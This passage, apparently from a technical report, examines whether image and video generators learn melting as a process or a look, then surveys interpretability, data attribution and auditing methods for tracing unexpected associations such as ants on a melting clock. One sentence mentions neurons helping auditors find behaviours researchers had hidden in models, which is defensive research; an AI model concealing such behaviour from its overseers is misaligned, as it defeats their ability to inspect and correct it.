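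Chen and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to objects that were not in the fine-tuning data, which suggests that a generator can learn a state separately from the objects that have it. This result may not extend to melting. Melting leaves visible signs, which makes it easier to learn in that respect than emptiness, which is defined by what is missing. But melting also changes an object's entire outline, which makes it harder to learn than emptying a shelf, where the shelf keeps its shape.

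### Copying the nearest case

Video models have an advantage over image generators because their training data show things changing. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, Kang and colleagues (2024) used simple mechanics to test whether video models learn general rules from such data or only remember examples. According to the project page, they built a two-dimensional simulator with plain geometric shapes, which gave them unlimited training videos of objects that obeyed laws such as inertia and the conservation of energy.

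The models were perfect on new videos within the range of their training. They improved on new combinations of familiar elements as the researchers increased the scale, but they failed outside the training range even at greater scale. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating the closest training example instead of working out general rules, and call this case-based generalisation.

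When no training example matched on every property, the models prioritised colour, then size, then velocity, then shape. So if one example matched in colour and another in shape, a model would tend to follow the one that matched in colour.

If the same ordering applies to melting, a blue comb might melt like a blue ice pop and a white comb like a candle, although both are plastic. It would therefore also be useful to vary only the comb's colour in the test, since a model that had learned the process should melt both combs in the same way.

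The result may not apply to large commercial models. The simulated objects were rigid and had no texture or temperature, and the models had learned only from these videos. A large commercial model was trained on far more kinds of object and has a text encoder that may connect combs with plastic. But it also has many more examples to draw on, so it could produce convincing results for a wide range of prompts by imitating them, without having learned how melting works.

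Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) are much more optimistic in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They gave Google's Veo 3 a starting image and an instruction, without further training, and generated 12 videos for each of 62 tasks. They report that the model could represent flammability, buoyancy, air resistance, the behaviour of soft and rigid bodies, and the mixing of coloured light and paint. Representing which materials burn is fairly close to representing which ones melt, but they don't list melting among the physical properties.

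The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wiedemer and colleagues count any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has an ability, so one good video in 12 would be enough. They didn't try to determine how much the test scenes differed from Veo 3's training data, which is not public. Their results show that the model can often produce the right outcome, while Kang and colleagues tested how a model arrives at an outcome.

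Veo's interface also uses a language model to rewrite prompts, so some of the knowledge may have come from that model. Wiedemer and colleagues checked that a language model could not reliably solve some of the puzzles, such as mazes, from the picture alone. This check would be less useful for physics, because a language model can certainly predict that paper burns and ice melts.

### How a benchmark scores an ice cube

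Benchmarks from 2026 examine physical changes in more detail. *PhyMetric* (Meng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,115 scenes, including 25 of melting, in 50 physical categories. Each scene has eight yes-or-no questions. Four describe something that should happen and four something that should not, so guessing scores 50%.

For one scene, the open model Wan2.2 generated a video of an ice cube on a warm metal plate melting into a small puddle over four seconds. A vision-language model then judged three frames, from near the beginning, the middle and the end. It also received notes that a language model had written from the caption. The notes explained that the ice should steadily shrink while the water grows. One question was whether the cube visibly lost volume. The judge answered yes, with 84% confidence, because the cube took up less of the plate and had a thin film of liquid around it.

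This question is well chosen because an image of a glossy ice cube with a few drips and no loss of volume should fail it. But it doesn't test whether the amount of water matches the amount of missing ice. If much of the cube has gone, a thin film of water is far too little.

The caption also states the result, including the puddle, so a model can pass by drawing it without predicting what a warm plate does to ice. To test that prediction, researchers would have to leave the outcome out of the prompt. Meng and colleagues mention another benchmark, VideoVerse, which tests whether models can infer consequences that the prompt doesn't state.

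The timing is physically doubtful as well. Melting a 2 cm ice cube takes about 2,450 joules. Even in perfect contact with the cube, a thick aluminium plate at 40 °C would supply only about a third of that in four seconds. Yet according to the notes for the judge, little or no ice should remain by the end. A generator that had learned the process and showed the heat flow accurately could therefore lose marks, while one that reproduced a familiar time-lapse sequence would do well.

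The four models that Meng and colleagues tested scored between 71% and 77% on the full benchmark with the default judge. The paper doesn't report a separate score for melting. The models did best on questions about the number of objects (90%) and worst on those about appearance (66%), which include changes of surface and transparency. They also did relatively poorly on questions about size. These results suggest that the models have trouble with the kinds of change that melting involves, but the evidence is indirect because each average covers many other phenomena.

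A video can score above 50%, the level of guessing, even if the main event never happens. If the ice cube just sits on the plate, "no" is still the correct answer to "Does the cube grow?" and "yes" is still the correct answer to "Is there an ice cube on the plate?" Such a video could score well above 50% if few of the questions concern the change itself.

The judges are not very reliable either. Their scores for 100 scenes correlated only weakly with those of human annotators (0.10 to 0.25). The specific questions do seem necessary, because when the researchers replaced them with one general question about whether the video was physically correct, all three judges fell to about 50%. The models are fairly small open ones, and the best commercial systems may do considerably better.

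The choice of objects is the main limitation in testing whether the generator learns a process or a look. The melting scenes include ice, candles, butter, ice cream, chocolate, crayons and a block of lead. All of these ordinarily melt, so a model could succeed by recalling how each one usually looks at each stage. A comb or a chess piece would be a much better test of whether the model can transfer melting to something new.

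### A snowman that stays solid

In *VARI*, Zhu, Chan and colleagues (2026) include one comparison, of a snowman that is supposed to melt, that clearly shows the difference between drips and melting. They wanted video models to respond consistently to different wordings of the same request, so they trained HunyuanVideo-1.5 on groups of prompts with the same meaning, using videos that an automatic check had confirmed as right or wrong.

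The original model's snowman stays essentially intact. After training with an older method, VideoDPO, the snowman drips in a small patch at most and keeps its shape, which fits a model that has learned the look of melting but not the process. After training with VARI, the snowman steadily loses volume and collapses. This passes two of the tests proposed for the comb, since the volume falls and the events happen in the right order. But melting snowmen are a familiar sight, so the model may be reproducing a sequence from its training videos.

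Zhu and colleagues chose their examples to show clear improvements, so the snowman example doesn't show how often VARI succeeds. On a standard benchmark, VARI scored 9.6 out of 100 for attributes that change during a video, while the original model scored 7.5 and the best alternative 10.0. For attributes that stay constant, VARI scored 86.6 and the original model 79.8. The two categories may differ in difficulty or scoring, but all five versions did very poorly on attributes that change.

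The training covered attributes, actions, spatial relations, counting and sequences of events, but had no category for physics. Some of the 5,000 training requests may have involved melting. If few did, the original model probably already had much of the ability it needed to depict a melting snowman, and the training taught it to use that ability when the prompt required it.

Better prompts can have a similar effect. *Neural Rendering Compiler* (2026) describes a video in which sugar was supposed to dissolve in iced tea. With the original prompt, the spoon never entered the tea and a mound of sugar stayed on the surface. The researchers rewrote the prompt to specify that the spoon enters the tea two seconds in and stays under while the crystals dissolve. In the new video, the sugar had dissolved by the final frame. Dissolving is a different process from melting, but in both a solid has to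 disappear into a liquid.

This is a single example, and it supports both readings. The model could depict sugar dissolving, so it had at least some concept of it when it first failed. But it succeeded only after someone wrote out the steps, and a model that had learned the process should have been able to work them out from the mention of sugar, a spoon and tea.

### Knowing the end state without the path to it

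If a generator has learned a look, it should be better at drawing the result of a change than the change itself. *Bootstrapping Video Interaction Generation with Synthetic State Transitions* (2026) describes a system built around such a gap. Jang, Kim and colleagues found that video models often failed to show an interaction between objects and its result from a text prompt alone. So they had an image generator draw the scene before the interaction, and an image editor alter that picture to show the result. A video model then filled in the frames between the two.

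Even with both pictures, the model often produced sudden cuts or unnatural transformations. The researchers tried combining it with a second model that received only the first picture. Simply blending the two models' outputs produced ghosting, in which the start and end states appeared as overlaid transparent layers, like the double exposure from interpolating between photos of a clock and a candle. Gradually changing the balance between the two models as the video progressed reduced the problem.

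Jang and colleagues then fine-tuned Wan 2.1 on 1,525 of the resulting clips. Its average score rose from 3.15 to 3.28 out of 5 when it generated videos from a starting picture in the usual way. Most of the gain came from the score for how clearly the videos showed the interaction, which rose from 2.90 to 3.20. The score for whether the interaction caused the change rose from 2.86 to 3.05, but physical plausibility slipped from 2.98 to 2.92. An AI judge gave these scores, and its plausibility ratings correlated at only 0.37 with human ratings, so the small drop may not be real. Still, there is little sign that examples of changes taught the model much physics.

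The study covers many kinds of interaction, such as folding paper and pouring juice, but doesn't report results for melting. Its approach does show why a convincing still picture of a melted object is limited evidence that a generator has learned how things melt. An image editor can produce an object's final state even if no model can show how the object got there.

### Where the evidence points

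If the model draws drips on a snowman that keeps its size, or a puddle that appears before the ice shrinks, that would suggest it has learned the look of melting rather than the process. If it melts the snowman correctly after a clearer prompt or some general training, it probably already had the ability but failed to connect the original prompt to it. Partial success with unfamiliar objects would suggest that the model has learned a transformation it can reuse, especially if the objects kept their own colour and material as they melted.

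On the available evidence, the safest explanation for most still pictures of melting things seems to be that the generator has learned a reusable look. Isola and colleagues' recogniser shows that such a look exists in ordinary photographs and carries over between materials, and learning it helps a generator predict pixels. Video models probably learn something more, since some can show the loss of volume in the right order. It is unclear whether they learn the process itself, because the tests used familiar objects and the prompts usually described the outcome.

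There is even less evidence from inside the networks. Nobody appears to have isolated an internal representation of melting in an image or video generator, although researchers have done so for colour. Researchers could compare a generator's internal activity for solid and melted candles, chocolate and butter, and find the change common to all three. They could then add that change while the generator draws a blue plastic comb. If the comb sagged into a blue puddle, the generator would have a reusable representation of melting. If it acquired yellowish drips, the representation would still be tied to wax and butter. Even if the comb sagged, the generator might have learned only what melting looks like, so researchers would also need to vary the heat or the material and test whether the representation changes in response.

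## Why a single association is hard to trace to its cause

Suppose a developer enters the prompt "a melting clock on a shelf" and the generator draws ants crawling over the dial, though the prompt doesn't mention them. The ants may come from Dalí's painting of melting watches, which includes a watch covered in ants. The generator may have learned from reproductions of the painting, or the text encoder may link melting clocks to Dalí because people write about them together. The generator may instead have learned that ants gather on melting ice cream. Or the starting noise may have happened to put dark specks on the dial, which the generator gradually turned into insects.

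A few simple checks can narrow down the cause. The developer can read the prompt that the generator received, in case a language model expanded it and added the ants. Generating another 100 pictures from different noise would show whether the ants appear regularly or only by chance. If they appear in 60 of those pictures, but in none made with the prompt "a wooden clock", the word "melting" matters, though how it leads to ants is still unknown.

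### Attention maps

The quickest way to look inside the generator is with an attention map, which shows how much each patch of the picture draws on each token of the prompt. The network computes a vector $q_i$ for patch $i$ and a vector $k_j$ for token $j$. The patch's weight for that token is

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The developer can shade every patch by its weight for "clock". Many studies have found that the map for an object's name tends to pick out that object, as Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) note in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*.

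A single association is hard to trace partly because there are so many maps. Even the largest generator that Wang, Fan and Pan trained was small, with 12 layers and 12 attention heads in each (a head is a separate copy of the operation above). It took 14 steps to make a picture and ran twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without. This produced 4,032 maps for every token in a single picture. The researchers had to average the maps by type of word and type of region to find any pattern in them.

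A bigger problem is that a map shows which token a patch draws on, but not what information that token carries. Wang, Fan and Pan trained generators on simple pictures with captions such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". One version received a fixed random vector for each word, and another received vectors from T5. In the T5 version, blocking the words for the spatial relation had little effect on where the objects went, but blocking the name of the second shape cut accuracy on shapes, colour matching and positions by 50%. T5 had mixed the relation into the vector for "circle", so the map for "above" would not have shown where the generator got the relation.

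The same could happen with the ants. If T5 has mixed an association with Dalí into the vector for "clock", the ants' patches may draw on "clock", and the attention map will look ordinary. The weights for each patch must also add up to 1, so a patch always attends to something, even if no token is very useful. Many tokens are dispensable. When Kaplan and colleagues removed the tokens that could not produce their word or phrase alone, about 98% of the pictures that had matched the prompt still did.

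### Sparse autoencoders

To find out what the network represents at the ants' patches, the developer could use a sparse autoencoder, as Tarng and colleagues did with Claude. It rewrites a layer's activity $a$ as a sum of features:

$$a\approx b+\sum_i f_i(a)\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(a)$ is how active feature $i$ is, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstructions that use few features at once. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one recognisable thing, and the developer can list the features that are active where the ants are.

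Researchers still have to work out what each feature means. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) did this for one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by searching for latents that activate a chosen feature as strongly as possible. One feature produced strokes running from top left to bottom right. The training pictures that activated it had no object in common, but they all had a diagonal composition, which would have been easy to miss from the pictures alone. Another feature produced human figures. Single channels of the same layer were much harder to interpret, and one produced a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and feathers.

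The results come from a handful of features in an old model, and the researchers judged them by eye because the field has no accepted measure of how interpretable a feature is. A feature's meaning can also depend on the step. The human-figure feature was most often active at three stages but produced people at only two of them. For a complete account, the developer would have to examine each feature at up to 1,000 noise levels.

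Sparse autoencoders can find features that score well on the usual measures even in language models with random weights, so a high-scoring feature isn't necessarily something the network learned.

### From a correlation to a cause

Suppose the developer finds a feature for surrealist paintings that is active whenever ants appear. The feature may have caused the network to draw the ants. But the network takes in the unfinished picture at every step, so the ants may equally have appeared for some other reason and then activated the feature. Or the vector for "clock" may have caused both.

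An intervention can separate these possibilities. The developer switches the feature off, keeps the same noise and prompt, and checks whether the ants disappear while the clock stays. In their work on colour, Pach and colleagues first read colours from the latent space, then intervened by moving the coordinates to change them.

Readable features don't always pass this test. When Szokalski and Modrzejewski added the human-figure feature to the network's activity, they mostly got uniform grey-blue pictures without people. They may have added too much of it, or the feature may respond to human figures without being enough to produce them.

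Circuit studies try to identify all the parts of a model that do a job together. In the version of their generator with random word vectors, Wang, Fan and Pan found a circuit with two main parts. One attention head processes the spatial relation. For "above", it produces a gradient across the picture that is strongest at the top, and uses it to mark the patches where the first object belongs. This happens from the first step, before the picture has taken shape. A head in a later layer then directs the marked patches to the word for the object's shape.

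Switching off the relation head cut accuracy on positions from 67% to 33%, and switching off the shape head cut accuracy on shapes from 90% to 76%. Switching off other heads made little difference. When the researchers fed the relation head's output straight into the shape head, the marked patches attended to the word "square". Without that output there was no clear pattern, so the shape head depends on the relation head.

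In the T5 version, subtracting the part of the second shape's vector that represented "lower left" and adding three times the part for "lower right" moved the objects accordingly, without changing their shapes or colours.

The developer wants this kind of explanation for the ants, but it would be hard to get. The two versions performed about equally well but worked differently inside, so a circuit found in one generator may not exist in another. Inserting "the" before the second object also cut the T5 version's accuracy on positions from 81% to 50%, while the other version stayed at about 85%. The researchers had trained both versions on just three shapes and two colours. When they tried their tools on PixArt-Sigma, an existing generator, they found a few attention heads associated with position, but the generator could do the task to a meaningful degree for only 8 of 30 pairs of objects.

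Causes are also harder to trace in larger models. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models* (2025) analyses circuits in a face generator with 262 million weights, about a tenth as many as SDXL, and warns that larger models may spread a function over redundant parts. If two parts can each produce the ants, switching off only one changes nothing, and the developer may wrongly conclude that neither is responsible.

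The closest precedent for the ants is the red stop sign that Mazur and colleagues traced through FLUX-schnell, but they already knew to look for red. Even a complete circuit for the ants would explain only how this network gets from the prompt to the ants, not why training produced that circuit.

### Which training pictures mattered

Data attribution looks for the training pictures that most influenced a generated one. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) use a strict definition, under which a set of training pictures is influential if a generator trained from scratch without them can no longer produce the generated picture.

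Nobody can apply this definition directly. The test generator had 118,287 training pictures, which is tiny by current standards, but removing each pair in turn would still take about 7 billion training runs. Removing one picture at a time would take 118,287 runs and might reveal nothing, because a generator that loses one picture of an ant can learn from the others.

They therefore turned the problem round. Instead of removing training pictures and checking the generated one, they make the generator unlearn the generated picture and check which training pictures suffer. The weights $\theta$ change in the direction that raises the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the generated picture $\hat{z}$:

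$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}F^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat{z},\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the change and $N$ is the number of training pictures. $F$ estimates how much the rest of the training data depends on each weight, so dividing by it protects the weights that matter for everything else. Each training picture $z$ then gets a score for how much worse the generator has become at predicting it:

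$$\tau(\hat{z},z)=\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_{\text{after}})-\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_{\text{before}})$$

If reproductions of Dalí's painting get high scores when the generator unlearns the clock with ants, they are suspects.

To test whether the scores identify real causes, the researchers retrained the generator without the highest-scoring training pictures. They did this from scratch for each of 110 generated pictures and measured how much the loss on that picture rose. They repeated the test for other methods, including DINO, which finds similar-looking pictures, and D-TRAK, which estimates influence from the direction each training picture would push the weights. The table gives the rise in loss, in thousandths.

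| Pictures removed | At random | DINO | D-TRAK | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (0.4%) | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 (0.8%) | 3.5 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 4,000 (3.4%) | 3.5 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The scores identify pictures that mattered, since removing those pictures did far more damage than removing the same number at random. But the method's advantage over D-TRAK is within the margin of error, and removing D-TRAK's choices changed the pixels of the regenerated pictures more. Without the protection term, the method did no better than chance.

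The table also gives some idea of how widely influence spreads. Removing the top 500 pictures raised the loss by 2.1 thousandths more than random removal did. Removing the 3,000 pictures ranked between 1,000 and 4,000 added another 3.1 thousandths. On average, each of those lower-ranked pictures still mattered about a quarter as much as one in the top 500. This calculation is rough because the effects of pictures don't simply add up, but it doesn't suggest that a few originals were responsible for each result. With billions of training pictures, the influence of each could be much smaller still.

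Unlearning is also slow. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025), generating a picture took 21.5 seconds, but scoring the small training set for that one picture took 2.28 hours on one processor. At that rate, scoring a set of 400 million pictures would take about 11 months. The researchers then trained a faster network to predict the slow method's rankings. On the small dataset, it took about 19 milliseconds per query and was nearly as good: the loss rose by 0.00935 when they removed 4,000 pictures.

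They also applied the fast method to Stable Diffusion, but retraining it to check the results was too expensive. They tested only whether the fast rankings matched the slow ones among the 100,000 candidates closest to each generated picture. For a melting clock, those candidates might not include photos of ants on ice cream. The slow method's rankings for Stable Diffusion also followed caption similarity more than picture similarity. If that is a flaw, the method could miss a painting full of ants whose caption never mentions them.

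Most scores apply to the whole picture, but the developer cares only about the ants. The unlearning method can be restricted to one region, and Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues used this to find separate training pictures for a motorcycle and a stop sign in the same scene, but they didn't retrain to check the result. They also acknowledge that scoring pictures one by one ignores interactions within groups. The fast version predicts only the order of the pictures, so the developer can't use it to find out whether ten pictures dominate or 10,000 contribute equally.

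Even a reliable list of the training images that influenced a picture would need interpretation. If the list for a picture of a clock with ants on it contained both Dalí reproductions and photos of ants on ice cream, the developer would not know which had taught the generator to put ants on the clock.

### When several things cause the ants together

Each method so far covers part of the system, but the ants may depend on several parts at once. Suppose they appear only when the text encoder's vector leans towards Dalí and the noise happens to put dark specks on the dial. Changing either one removes the ants, so both are causes, and there is no good way to say what percentage each contributed.

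The decoder could also contribute. It probably doesn't create a whole colony of ants, but it might turn an ambiguous smudge into a shape with legs. The developer could test this by slightly changing the latent numbers at that spot and decoding again. If the ant becomes a scratch or a numeral, the latent grid had not clearly specified an ant.

Generating an image in steps makes an intervention harder to interpret. If the developer switches off a feature early, the whole composition may change, and the ants may disappear only because the clock has moved. If the developer switches it off late, the ants are already in the grid, and the network may preserve them regardless of what first put them there. An informative test would have to come between these extremes, at a point that could differ from one picture to the next.

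Tracing is easier in simpler systems, such as small convolutional networks, where researchers can use Kamb and Ganguli's patch formula to identify the training patches that contributed to a picture.

### Asking the model

If the generator is part of a unified model, the developer can ask it why it drew the ants. It might answer that they are a reference to Dalí. That hypothesis is sensible and may be right, but the model's answer is weak evidence for it.

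When asked to explain a picture it drew, a model produces the reply like any other text, by predicting what should come next given the conversation and perhaps the finished picture. An art student who had never seen the system could give the same explanation by looking at the picture. Ordinary training doesn't reward the model for reporting which of its features were active while it drew, and the modal aphasia experiments found that models often can't state in words what they can draw. In some chat systems, one network makes the picture and a different one answers questions about it.

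The developer could test such explanations by showing the model a picture from a different generator and asking why it drew the ants. If it mentions Dalí just as confidently, its explanations don't depend on how the picture was made. A record of the expanded prompt is much better evidence, because the generator received that text. If the prompt contains "in the style of Dalí", the developer can delete the phrase and generate the picture again from the same noise.

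### The case for optimism about neurons

Tracing an association would be easier if each neuron, a unit that outputs a single number, had a clear meaning. For years, most researchers thought that neurons in large networks responded to too many unrelated concepts to be interpreted individually. The best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network that has more concepts to store than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders became popular as a way to separate these concepts.

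In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread this evidence. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the new explanation is that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that both have. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features but the same size and data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

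Cammarata also examined a language model, Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. About 90% of these outputs had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and says the figures depend on what counts as one job and how far the audit looks into weak activity.

Later studies tested related claims with interventions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. From a description alone, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, when the alternatives were random text.

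In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied what neurons contribute to a language model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. A cause can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable. In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

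Neurons may also make circuits easier to trace. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons can describe a language model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders can, which removes one reason for training an autoencoder.

Other researchers are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the top models' inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

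*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open language models needs per token to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Even a developer who understood every one of those neurons would have far too many to trace by hand. AI agents might be able to do much of that work.

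It isn't clear whether any of this holds for image generators, because InceptionV1 only labels images and the later studies are about language models. The closest evidence from a generator suggests that it doesn't, since Szokalski and Modrzejewski found single channels in Stable Diffusion 1.5 much less clear than the features of a sparse autoencoder. But they compared them in only one layer of an old model, and its channels aren't the type of neuron that Cammarata counted. A proper test would repeat the Qwen audits on a recent diffusion transformer, at several noise levels, and check the descriptions by switching neurons off during image generation.

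The developer might be able to make some progress before that test. In systems such as MOSS-Image, the text encoder is itself a language model, so researchers could try the new methods on it now. If a neuron for Dalí responded to "a melting clock", they could switch that neuron off before the generator received the vectors and see whether the ants still appeared in the image.

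## Why unlisted associations are hard to find by testing

Somebody has to notice an association before anyone can look for its cause, as the developer did with the ants on the clock. Software testers normally work from a specification, which lists what a program should do, and report any departure from it. Image generators have no specification for associations, because nobody has listed what a model should connect with melting, clocks or anything else. An auditor therefore has to search for surprises without knowing what they look like, then decide whether each one is a useful inference, a default or an error.

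### How many tests a full search would need

Suppose a generator has 10,000 concepts. That is a realistic number: in *Bias Beyond Demographics* (2025), GPT-4o went through the captions of a general photo collection and listed 12,848 attributes that might bias a model. The researchers kept only the 3,857 to which it gave high ratings for social impact, a cut that ants on a clock would hardly have survived. The numbers of possible pairs and triples of 10,000 concepts are

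$$\binom{10{,}000}{2}\approx 50\text{ million},\qquad \binom{10{,}000}{3}\approx 167\text{ billion}$$

An association may also appear only occasionally. If a prompt produces ants in a share $p$ of its pictures, the chance that $n$ pictures contain none is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the auditor needs enough clean pictures to bring this chance down to 5%:

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 300$$

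Testing one prompt is manageable, but testing a prompt for every pair of concepts would take 15 billion pictures, nearly as many as people make with OpenAI's tools in four weeks. Testing every triple would take 50 trillion pictures, or about 240 years' worth at the same rate.

These totals overstate how many pictures are needed. Pictures for the prompt "a clock" can reveal anything the generator associates with clocks, so 300 pictures for each of the 10,000 single-concept prompts, or 3 million in total, would cover every link from one concept in the prompt to one in the picture. Examining the pictures is the hard part. If a judge can check for only one concept at a time, each picture requires 10,000 checks, or 30 billion in total.

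The figure of 300 also depends on a single ant being enough to show an association. Many things appear in pictures whatever the prompt, so the auditor needs a comparison. If one prompt produces ants in 2% of pictures and another in 1%, the auditor needs about 2,300 pictures for each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At that level, 50 million such comparisons would produce about 2.5 million false alarms even if the generator had no real associations.

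### Effects that appear only in combination

Suppose the prompts "a melting candle" and "a wooden clock" never produce ants, but "a melting clock" produces them in 60% of pictures. An auditor who tests melting and clocks separately will find nothing wrong. All 10,000 concepts could pass such a test no matter how many pairs failed.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, studied a version of this problem in which two harmless things, such as a syringe and white powder, create a harmful meaning together. They had a language model suggest such pairs while playing people of different ages, faiths and occupations, and experts checked the results. Only 51 pairs remained, about one per million of the possible pairs among 10,000 concepts. The researchers wrote about 20,000 prompts and tested 13 models. FLUX.1 drew the requested concepts together in 99.35% of cases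 and avoided the harmful meaning in only 1.57%.

With these pairs, unlike the ants, the generator drew just what the prompt requested, and the harm lay in how people would interpret the picture. But these pairs are also hard to find by testing. Filters for forbidden things missed many of the pictures, and a detector trained on some of the pairs did worse on pairs it had not seen. Some weaker models looked safer only because they failed to draw both things, so a better generator may produce harmful combinations that an audit of its predecessor could not have found.

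The format of the picture and the language of the prompt can also matter. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) tested four commercial models, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, and found more biased content in storyboards and comics than in single photos, and more with a Korean set of prompts than with an English one. An audit that used only English prompts for single photos would have underestimated the bias.

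Auditors can reduce the number of pictures they need by putting several concepts in one prompt. A prompt with ten concepts contains 45 pairs, so in principle about 1.1 million prompts could cover all 50 million pairs. At 300 pictures per prompt, that is 333 million pictures instead of 15 billion. But generators often leave objects out of crowded scenes or mix up the objects' colours, and the other eight concepts may suppress the effect the auditor is looking for.

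### What audits have found

Since a full search is not feasible, auditors need ways to decide where to look. *OpenBias* (2024) describes one of the first systems that did not start from a fixed list of biases. A language model reads a set of captions and proposes biases the pictures might show. The generator makes pictures from the same captions, and another model checks for each proposed bias by answering questions about the pictures. Tests on three versions of Stable Diffusion found the familiar social biases, but also preferences for Apple laptops and yellow trains. A bias in the type of motorcycle appeared only in tests that took each caption's context into account.

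The system can find only what the language model proposes. For a caption about a person holding a hot dog with onions, the model proposed checking the person's gender, age and activity, but the generated pictures showed no person. Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, whose own method is described below, use this example to show that questions that suit a caption can be useless for the pictures generated from it.

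Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, started from the pictures instead. They used a detector that labels and locates the objects it can recognise, then counted how often each appeared and which appeared together. One of their measures, lift, is high when two objects appear together more often than chance would predict. It is the same ratio that appears inside the logarithm in Huh and colleagues' theorem.

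With Stable Diffusion 2.1, nearly all of the pictures for "a person with a disability" contained a wheelchair. The prompt about a limb difference produced people in shorts, who tended to appear with sticks. The researchers found that these sticks looked like branches and may have been the generator's attempt at crutches. Someone listing biases to check would be unlikely to include sticks.

They also examined synthetic pictures generated from the category names of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photos. They followed up an odd combination of dreadlocks with beanies and ski masks, and found that "turnstile" had produced pictures of a band called Turnstile, and "redbone", a breed of dog, had produced pictures of people. A third audit covered Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of pictures preferred by users, which developers use to train reward models. The audit found child sexual abuse material and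 sexualised pictures of women, in some cases for prompts that had not requested nudity. The dataset's creators had filtered it with a list of forbidden words, and they took it offline when they learned of the findings.

This approach also scales poorly. If the detector finds 1,000 different things, there are about 500,000 pairs to examine, and some will have a high lift by chance.

A third strategy is to search for prompts that bring out a bias. Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025), in *MineTheGap*, did this with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates in each round and varies them to produce the next. Each round had 15 prompts. For each prompt, the generator made 15 pictures and a language model wrote 15 descriptions of what the prompt could mean. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between description $i$ and picture $j$, the score is

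$$\frac{\tfrac12\left(Q\{\max_j S_{ij}\}+Q\{\max_i S_{ij}\}\right)}{\text{average of all } S_{ij}}$$

where $Q$ picks the fourth-lowest of 15 values. The first term is low if several descriptions have no matching picture, and the second if several pictures match no description. A low score therefore indicates bias. The five prompts with the lowest scores survived, each produced two variations, and five random prompts completed the next round.

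The search found that FLUX-schnell always put a playing dog on grass and that Stable Diffusion 2.1 always showed violets in close-up. In 36 of 40 comparisons, most people judged the pictures for the prompt found by the search to be at least as biased as those for a random prompt. The generators could usually draw the missing alternatives when a prompt described them, so the search had found defaults rather than gaps in ability.

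With 15 prompts per round and 15 pictures per prompt, 25 rounds take about 5,600 pictures, far fewer than a full search would need. But the method finds only strong defaults. An association that appears in 1% of pictures would be missing from a set of 15 pictures 86% of the time. Even if it did appear, a single odd picture would barely change the score, which ignores the three lowest values.

Auditors can also compare generated pictures with real ones. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) breaks both kinds of picture into features and looks for those that are much more common in one than the other. In four popular models, it found too few bird feeders and DVDs and too many palm trees and wooden backgrounds, without anyone having to decide beforehand what to look for. The method works best for things whose overall frequency is wrong.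 It could miss ants that appear only on melting clocks, because they would hardly change the total number of ants.

*Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compared models on three general measures, including how often their pictures leave out or add objects. These scores help rank models, but a developer can't tell from them which objects to worry about.

### When the auditor knows that something is there

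The search is still hard even when every picture contains the unlisted thing. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Zheng and Fang (2026) set up six cases in which an auditor has an ordinary prompt and 500 pictures that also show something the prompt doesn't mention. For "President is writing a speech for the nation", the pictures showed a bald president with a red tie. A program searched for ten tokens to add to the prompt so that it matched the pictures as closely as possible, as measured by CLIP.

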